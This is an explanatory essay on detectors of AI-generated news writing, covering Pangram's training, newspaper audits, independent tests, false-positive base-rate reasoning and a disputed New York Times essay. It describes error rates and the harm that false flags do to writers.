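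The classifier was trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target from 1 to 0.95 to prevent overconfidence. This training pushes its confidence toward 95% whether or not a verdict is correct, so the average of about 96% that Ozdemir cites as a sign of reliability doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

Turkish newspapers may still use AI. In January 2026 one of them printed a line-up for a Fenerbahçe football match that included players who had left the club, and ChatGPT gave Ozdemir almost the same list. The classifier could also be missing text by other chatbots, which would make 2.5% too low. Ozdemir acknowledges that, without labels on the new articles, the low share may be accurate or may mean that the classifier failed to generalise. A few hundred more human articles from 2021 would have narrowed the range considerably.

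### How Pangram is trained

Pangram, the commercial detector that readers used on Jonathan Alpert's essay, is a supervised classifier like the OpenAI detector. It differs in its training data and in how the company chooses that data. Emi (2025) explains the method in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, on Pangram's blog.

The training set covers many kinds of writing, including technical, scientific and creative texts, reviews and blog posts. Emi argues that a classifier with broad training copes better with unfamiliar writing than one trained for a single purpose. Most examples are easy, though, and by Emi's account they take a detector only to about 99% accuracy. The company therefore goes looking for difficult ones, a technique called hard negative mining:

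1. Search web-scale collections of text for human documents that happen to read like AI writing.
2. Have a language model write a similar-sounding document for each, a "synthetic mirror".
3. Add these examples to the training set and train again.

In TuringBench, the human and machine articles on one headline share a subject. In a mirror pair, the human document is also one of those a detector is most likely to wrongly flag as AI-written.

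The company also makes mistakes on human documents cost more during training. If *w* is the extra weight, the loss becomes

loss = −[*y* log *p* + *w*(1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The best possible classifier now gives odds of Λ/*w* instead of Λ, by the same derivation as for ordinary cross-entropy. Emi doesn't publish the weight, but suppose it is 10. The smooth explainers in the earlier example, four times as common among machine articles as among human ones, would get odds of 0.4 and a probability of 0.29, so the classifier would not flag them. For an ideal classifier, the weight has the same effect as a stricter threshold and doesn't change how it ranks articles. But mining can improve the ranking, because it trains the classifier on more of the cases it confuses.

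Pangram therefore relies on training on news. Emi says that news is harder to classify because it is formulaic, but that abundant data has made Pangram good at it.

### The audit of American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram for the largest audit of this kind in the American press. From June to September 2025, they collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers, mostly by checking each site's news feed about twice a week.

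Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning it classified some passages as human and others as AI. Together, the two groups make up 9.1% of the articles, or 17,059. The mixed label doesn't show whether AI polished a reporter's draft or a reporter completed an AI draft.

The share varied widely:

- Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 had 1.7% of their articles flagged, compared with 9.3% for smaller ones.
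- Weather had the highest share of any topic (27.7%), and stories about war and conflict had one of the lowest (4.3%).
- Articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, had 31.0% flagged, compared with 8.0% in English.
- Opinion pieces in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged as news articles in the same papers (4.5% against 0.7%).

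The researchers checked 100 flagged articles from different newspapers by hand and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. In 2026, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues published a new version of the audit under the same title. It adds a factual check in which AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated (made-up) claims.

#### How often does Pangram flag genuine news?

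The audit cites Emi's blog post for a false positive rate on news of 0.001%, or one article in 100,000, which Pangram measured itself. The company tests on collections of 10,000 to 10 million documents that predate ChatGPT and were kept out of training, but Emi doesn't say how many were news articles. Establishing a rate this low takes about 300,000 genuine articles with no false positives, because the upper limit on the rate is then roughly 3 divided by the number of articles.

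A detector can also score misleadingly high on a held-out set that comes from the same source as its training data. Emi gives an example from Pangram's early days. When the company first trained on Wikipedia, the model did very well on held-out articles and badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The human articles in the training data had oddly formatted pronunciation symbols, and the model had learned to rely on those.

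The audit's main result doesn't depend on a false positive rate as low as 0.001%, which would produce about two false alarms in 186,507 articles. A rate of 0.1% would produce fewer than 190, about 1% of the flagged articles, and even a rate of 1% would explain only 11% of them. Pangram would have to wrongly flag about 9% of genuine news articles for false alarms alone to produce the 9.1% result.

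The smaller figures are more sensitive to false positives. Pangram flagged 0.7% of about 10,000 news articles in the three national papers. A false positive rate of 0.1% would account for about a seventh of the flagged articles, and a rate of 0.7% would account for all of them.

Two results in the audit suggest that the false positive rate is low in practice. Russell and colleagues traced ten reporters, most of them veterans, who had published both before and after ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before the release, but it flagged 15.7% of those from 2023 and 40.4% of those from 2025. If these reporters' own style resembled AI writing, Pangram should have flagged their older articles too. Pangram also flagged only 0.1% of the pieces published in the national opinion pages in the last months of 2022. Even if every flag was wrong, the false positive rate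 on such writing was then no more than about 0.1%.

A high share of flagged articles is weaker evidence of AI use for weather than for health or technology. Emi advises against running Pangram on template-based writing, and many forecasts are template-based. Some of the flags are certainly right, since Oregon Live, a site belonging to the chain Advance Publications, states in its forecasts that generative AI drafted them.

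Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of them labelled AI-generated by Pangram and half labelled human. GPTZero gave the same label to 78.4% of the first group and 98.4% of the second. If both samples are representative, GPTZero would have missed roughly 2,100 of the articles Pangram flagged as AI-generated and flagged roughly 2,700 from the much larger group Pangram labelled human. The two detectors would therefore have flagged similar numbers of articles overall while disagreeing about thousands of individual ones.

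Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who developed Pangram, co-wrote the audit. It uses the company's own figure for false alarms on news, so tests by people outside the company matter.

#### Independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tests Pangram and three other detectors on six kinds of text. The news portion has 300 human articles from before 2020 and an AI counterpart to each from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The AI articles average 458 words and the human ones 460, so length doesn't help a detector tell them apart.

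| Detector, on news | Human articles wrongly flagged | AI articles missed, by generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.26% | 0% to 1.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0% to 1.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 78% | 6% to 14% |

The last row is probably the smaller version of the OpenAI detector. It catches about 90% of the machine-written articles, but it also flags so many human ones that this is not impressive. Its age and narrow training explain its failure better than the lack of finetuning on news, since Jabarian and Imas did not finetune the commercial detectors on news either.

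These figures are somewhat optimistic because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold for news on the same articles they then scored, picking the value with the largest gap between TPR and FPR. Pangram's 0.08% can't be a rate out of 300 articles, since one false alarm would be 0.33%. It matches one false alarm in 1,200, probably because the researchers averaged over the comparisons with the four generators. Three hundred articles are enough to show that Pangram's false positive rate on news is probably below 1% or 2%, but too few to confirm a rate of one in 100,000.

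In 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested Pangram on 495 human-written passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and Pangram flagged none as AI-generated. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and none of the passages was news.

### Zero-shot detectors on old newspaper articles

Detectors with no training on labelled news also made very few false accusations in one large test. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, ran several detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017, before any GPT model existed. They kept the three that did best. Every article in the test is human, so any share below 100% consists entirely of false alarms:

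| Detector | Accuracy | False alarms in about 17,000 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.96% | about 7 |
| GPTZero | 99.88% | about 20 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 97.03% | about 500 |

The Post's articles have been online for years, so the scoring models behind Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT may have been trained on some of them. That should make the articles look more machine-written, as happened with the US Constitution, so Binoculars' result is more impressive.

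The test contains no machine-written articles, so its accuracy scores can't show how many such articles these detectors miss. A program that called every article human would score 100%. In other tests, one of these detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, missed many paraphrased articles.

Ansari and colleagues then applied the three detectors to about 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two detectors flagged it. Any such article must have been flagged by Binoculars or GPTZero, so if their error rates on the Post's articles also apply to these articles, the rule's false positive rate is at most 0.04% + 0.12%, or 0.16%. However, the rule misses AI-generated articles that only one detector flags.

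Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's release removes much of the remaining error. The flagged share of opinion pieces rose about tenfold at local papers, almost ninefold at college papers, and least at major outlets, which matches the pattern in the audit with Pangram. Among the flagged radio and broadcast items, Ansari and colleagues found weather forecasts and subscription advertisements that looked like the output of older template software rather than a language model.

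A zero-shot detector may work well for a newspaper that only wants to avoid false accusations, but a newspaper that wants to know how much AI text it publishes also needs to test what the detector misses.

### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can be prompted to detect AI-generated news without training or a threshold, but for years this worked badly. In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2023), Bhattacharjee and Liu asked ChatGPT to classify news articles, and it recognised only 2 of the roughly 2,000 written by ChatGPT. In 2025, GPT-4o still missed nearly all of o1-Pro's humanized articles.

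Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that this has changed. They gave each chatbot one document and a fixed prompt, with no examples, web access or tools. The prompt asks the chatbot to list its evidence with quotations, weigh it, and then estimate how much of the prose AI produced, from 0 to 1. An estimate of at least 0.5 counts as AI. The chatbot also answers the same questions about the document's ideas.

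On 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, including news, essays, fiction and peer reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3% of the fully AI-generated texts, and Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7%. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. The best chatbots caught only 81% to 83% of texts in which AI had rewritten or polished a person's work. Pangram has no comparable score there because it counts light editing differently.

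On a sample of 860 documents, chatbots' average accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o (2024) to 75% for GPT-5.2 (late 2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). Chatbots can also be cheaper. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram $376.

#### The test on November's news

Most of the 24 datasets are public, so a chatbot may have been trained on their documents. Desai and colleagues therefore also used 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, published after every model in the test was released. Nobody knows how the newspapers produced these articles, so the labels come from Pangram, which classified 188 as AI and 812 as human.

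| Model | Flagged among the 188 that Pangram called AI | Flagged among the 812 that Pangram called human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.2% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's model | 100% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 78.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0% | 20.6% |

The columns that look like a TPR and an FPR measure Claude Fable 5.2's agreement with Pangram. Fable cleared 9 articles that Pangram had flagged and flagged 15 that Pangram had cleared. If Pangram was right every time, Fable's false positive rate is 1.8%. If Fable was right every time, Pangram missed 15 of 194 AI articles and wrongly flagged 9 of 806 human ones, a false positive rate of 1.1%. That is about a thousand times the company's own figure for news. The test can't show which of these readings is correct, and it can't identify articles that both detectors got wrong.

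Desai and colleagues similarly suggest that the chatbots' apparent false alarms may be articles by new AI models that Pangram doesn't recognise. Bradley Emi and several of the university researchers worked on both this paper and the newspaper audit. The evidence that chatbots match Pangram on current news therefore comes from a team that includes Pangram staff and uses Pangram's labels. The results on the 24 datasets don't have this weakness, because their labels are based on how the texts were made.

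A news article's date is also a clue, separate from its style. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 used a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. When it used this reasoning on AI-written versions of human texts, its accuracy on prose fell from 80% to 35%. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered no more of the three strongest models' verdicts than rerunning the prompt did. DeepSeek's model was more affected by the change.

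### What each detector learned from

The Turkish classifier has the most direct supervision, since it is trained on thousands of labelled articles from the same newspapers it will classify. Kumarage and colleagues call this "task-specific supervision". The classifier takes few resources to train, but its estimate was still uninformative because too few human-written articles remained to measure its errors.

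Pangram also relies on labelled examples, which are far more numerous and varied. Its success on news shows that a detector doesn't need separate finetuning on news if its general training already covers news and recent generators, but not that labelled news is unnecessary. The OpenAI detector, trained only on web pages and GPT-2 output, is the closest thing in these tests to a supervised detector without that coverage, and it flagged 78% of genuine news as AI-generated.

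Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT need labels only for the threshold.

It is less clear what a prompted chatbot relies on. The user supplies no examples, and in a test of GPT-6.1 Sol on prose, the bare question gave 88% accuracy, against 90% for the full prompt. The knowledge must come from the model's own training, which by now includes a great deal of AI writing as well as human writing. A result from Desai and colleagues supports this. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the exact model behind a text, it was right for about half the texts from three models that had been public since before mid-2025, and for none from the 24 models released in 2026. It seems to learn a particular model's style only after that model's writing has circulated. Yet it named the right company for about 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including two models newer than itself, so part of what it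 has learned carries over to later models.

Some of those habits involve news style. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both associate a missing Oxford comma with news articles by OpenAI's models. J-Guard used the Oxford comma as a clue in 2023, but omitting it is now typical of OpenAI's models as well as AP style, so a rule learned from older articles could misclassify newer ones.

Whichever detector it chooses, a newspaper still needs articles known to be written by people, such as those in its own archive, to measure how often the detector wrongly flags them.

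## What does a flag on one article prove?

A flag shows only that the detector's score passed a threshold. How likely the article is to be machine-written depends on the detector's error rates and on the share of machine-written articles among all those the editor checks. That share cannot be determined from a single text.

### A thousand articles

Suppose a newspaper group publishes 1,000 articles and 90 of them are AI-generated, about the share that Pangram flagged in the American audit. A detector with a TPR of 90% flags 81 of the 90. With an FPR of 5%, it also flags about 46 of the 910 human-written articles. So only 64% of the articles it flags are AI-generated.

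The same result follows from a formula:

odds that a flagged article is machine-written = (machine articles / human articles) × (TPR / FPR)

Here that is 90/910 × 0.90/0.05, or 1.78 to 1. A better detector improves only the second factor. A TPR of 100% would raise the share of correct flags from 64% to just 66%, because the false flags would remain. The FPR and the share of machine-written articles matter far more:

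| FPR (with a TPR of 90%) | Correct flags if 9% of articles are machine-written | If 1.7% are | If 0.7% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 64% | 24% | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

The last two columns use the shares of articles that Pangram flagged at large newspapers and in the news pages of three national newspapers. The 40% in the first row is the rate at which a detector finetuned on CNN articles flagged BBC articles. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 5% in the same test. For 95% of its flags to be correct, a detector with this TPR would need an FPR below 0.47% in the first column and below 0.033% in the last.

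Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, makes the same calculation for student essays. If a detector is right about 95% of human essays and 95% of AI essays, 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of the essays are by AI, and 95% are correct when half are.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless detector

The table shows why a newsroom needs to know a detector's TPR at a very low FPR. *AEyeDE* (2026), which proposes a new detector, treats a high TPR at an FPR of 1% as a condition for using any detector. An FPR of 1% is still high for a national newspaper.

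AUROC can't replace this figure. If 8% of human articles, perhaps weather reports written from templates, score higher than every machine article and the other 92% score lower than all of them, the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of human articles catches no machine articles. A detector that scores 84% of machine articles above every human one and ranks the other 16% at random also has an AUROC of 0.92, yet it catches more than 84% of machine articles at an FPR of 1%.

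Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, found real detectors that differ almost this much. They tested seven detectors on seven kinds of text, such as peer reviews, computer code and dialogue, by four generators. For each kind they used 500 human texts and 100 from each generator. These are some of the results for peer reviews by GPT-4o (Wild and RADAR are trained classifiers):

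| Detector | AUROC | Machine reviews caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Wild | 0.925 | 0% |
| Binoculars | 0.925 | 69% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.885 | 65% |
| RADAR | 0.879 | 12% |
| Log-rank | 0.878 | 31% |

Across all their tests, AUROC tracked the TPR most closely at FPRs of 40% to 60%, which no editor would accept. An FPR of 1% on 500 texts allows five false flags, so a few odd human reviews may have decided some of these results, and a true rate of up to 3% could also have produced Wild's zero. None of the tasks was writing news, but the comparison is still a reason for caution about the *J-Guard* results, since the finetuned OpenAI detector's AUROC on ChatGPT's articles was also 0.925. A detector with that score could perform like either Binoculars or Wild in this comparison.

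A detector that ranks articles almost perfectly can still make many errors if its threshold is badly chosen. One of the Kazakh classifiers that Ozaman finetuned flagged 9.9% of human passages at its default threshold. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 90 of the 1,000 articles in the example, about as many as are machine-written.

### What "98% AI" means

Schnell imagines a detector that reports "98% AI-generated" for a student's essay. The number may be a raw model score, a percentile or the share of sentences that look machine-written, though most readers would take it as the probability that AI wrote the essay.

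The same score can mean very different things depending on the detector. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that, with the threshold set at 0.5, GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT 23.2%, the larger OpenAI detector 2.9% and Binoculars none. A GLTR score just above 0.5 is therefore almost no evidence that an article is AI-generated.

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a test by the science blogger Janelle Shane, who ran passages from her own 2019 book through detectors in late 2022. One detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one passage. The detector's underlying language model may have been trained on the book, which would make the book's wording unusually predictable to it, as happened when Binoculars scored the US Constitution.

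The probability that an article is machine-written depends on both the likelihood ratio Λ and the share of all articles that are machine-written. In the earlier example, smooth explainers were four times as common among machine articles as among human ones. If 9% of all articles are machine-written, the odds that a smooth explainer is machine-written are 90/910 × 4, or 0.40 to 1, which is a probability of 28%. An editor who accused every writer of a smooth explainer would be wrong most of the time, even though smoothness raises the probability from 9% to 28%.

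No detector can avoid this if human and machine writing overlap. When the two are equally common, Schnell notes, the lowest average error any detector can reach is

½ × (1 − TV), where TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*x* | machine) − *p*(*x* | human)|

Total variation (TV) is 0 if the two kinds of writing are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For the three types of article in the example, it is ½ × (0 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so even the best detector is wrong 35% of the time. To be certain that AI wrote an article, we would have to know that no person could have written it, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose. The overlap may be smaller when a detector has more information, such as a longer text.

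### Why an audit can be right when many of its flags are wrong

The formula for π in the previous section can correct for false flags when only the overall share of AI-generated articles matters. In the example, the detector with a 5% FPR would flag 12.65% of the articles. More than a third of those flags would be wrong, but the formula would still give the true share of 9%.

This works only if the error rates are accurate. If the detector's true FPR were 4% and the auditors assumed 5%, they would estimate 7.9%, however many articles they checked. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured the FPR on control collections of web pages and found it higher than the 1% targeted on benchmark texts. Dropping some of the test texts also lowered one detector's measured TPR on English AI text from 90% to 73%, so keeping them would have understated the share of AI writing by about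 a fifth.

In the newspaper audit, Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 national opinion pieces from 2022, an FPR of 0.10%, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.23%. In the summer of 2025, it flagged about 156 of 3,420 opinion pieces in the same papers. If the error rate hadn't changed, about three of those flags were false, or eight at the higher rate. The finding that some opinion writers use AI holds at either rate, but we can't tell from the flags which writers were wrongly flagged. Russell and colleagues write, "We do not assert definitive authorship attributions for any article."

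Of those flags, 86.5% were for mixed text, where errors may be more common. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled a human essay "AI", but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use.

### How journalists and readers use flags

By late 2026, detectors were a common tool around journalism. In *AI detectors become must-have software for anyone working in journalism*, Mintz (2026), the editor of the small nonprofit outlet Brookline.News, describes using Pangram to check job applicants' cover letters, freelance pitches, statements by town governments and emails from readers. He usually runs a check because something in the writing already seems suspicious, and he doesn't always act on the result.

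Readers also use detectors. The newsletter platform Substack made a deal with Pangram that lets readers scan its posts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future*. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) describes people running published writing through Pangram and credits the detector with revealing AI use at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

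Mintz starts with a suspicion, which raises the base rate. If half of the texts he suspects are machine-written, 95% of the flags from a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% are correct, instead of 64%. But an editor and a detector may react to the same features, so the detector probably misjudges more of the human texts that an editor finds suspicious. Only 82% of the flags would be correct if the FPR on those texts were 20%.

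Readers who scan everything and post only the flagged articles can make false accusations even if the detector is rarely wrong. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports Pangram's claim that it wrongly detects AI in only 1 of 24,000 cases. At that rate, scanning every article in the newspaper audit, which covered a single summer, would still produce about seven false accusations.

### The New York Times essay of 25 November 2026

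Jonathan Alpert's essay argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted screenshots of Pangram results showing that more than 70% of the text was probably AI-generated, and Harrison Dupré got the same result when she ran the essay through Pangram. She also tested several of Alpert's other 2026 articles. Pangram attributed more than 90% of the text in these to AI, including all of the text in a handful of them. It classified his articles from the 2010s, including one in the Times from 2012, as entirely human-written.

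Alpert says he used no AI to write the Times essay or any of the other pieces. He can't explain the difference in Pangram's results, but he says his writing has changed a lot since the 2000s and many editors have helped shape it. He has occasionally accepted spelling and grammar suggestions from his email or word-processing software. He also suspects that some of the online criticism is politically motivated. The Times did not respond to Harrison Dupré's request for comment.

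The older articles make it less likely that Pangram is misclassifying a style Alpert has always had. They don't rule out his own explanation, that his style has changed. The flags on his other recent articles add less evidence than they seem to, because a feature of his current prose that caused one false flag could cause the others too. His denial doesn't settle the matter either, since a writer would probably deny using AI whether or not he had used it.

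A flag also doesn't prove that a contributor broke a rule. In Schnell's account, one must first infer from a text's resemblance to machine writing that a machine produced it, then infer what a particular person did, and finally that this person broke the rules. Each step needs further evidence. Since May 2026 the Times has barred contributors from using generative AI to write, edit or polish their pieces, and a Pangram score can't show which of these a contributor did, if any.

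Drafts, notes and an editing history would be more direct evidence than another detector's result. Alpert asks whether writers must now spend time documenting how they work in case someone accuses them. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters log their AI use as they write and that outside contributors sign a statement about theirs.

### Should editors use detectors?

The strongest practical argument for detectors is the volume of submissions. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, told NPR that monthly submissions had doubled by February 2023, from about 1,100 in 2021, and that he had to stop accepting new ones for a time. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. Mintz argues that a freelancer who uses AI to write a pitch may not be able to deliver the story without it.

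A flag can also be useful without proving anything about authorship. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human. They found at least one made-up claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. An editor who checks the quotations and figures in a flagged article may find errors even when a person wrote it.

The argument against relying on a single flag is that a mistake can harm the writer. The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, compares the climate around detectors to "witch hunts". Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, told NPR that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she wrote herself. The client says the decision was based on experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flag. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, which suggests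 that detectors can change how honest writers write.

False flags may also affect some writers more than others. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI editing made them look more human. A later study of graduate-admission test essays found no such bias in detectors built for those essays, so the bias isn't inevitable, but a newspaper should test a detector on the writers it publishes.

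Clarke's rule is that a suspicious submission "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects the writer's reputation, but a wrongly rejected freelancer still loses the work and, if never told of the flag, can't respond to it.

Kumarage and colleagues advise that a human analyst make the final decision. This protects a reporter only if the analyst has other evidence. Most people can barely tell machine writing from human writing, so an analyst who sees only the article and its score will probably defer to the score.

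Unlike a detector, an editor can ask questions and follow up on the answers. The editor can ask where a quotation came from, call the source, or have the writer explain why a paragraph is there. Schnell recommends this kind of questioning for students but cautions that nerves and verbal fluency affect the answers and that people can manipulate drafts and notes.
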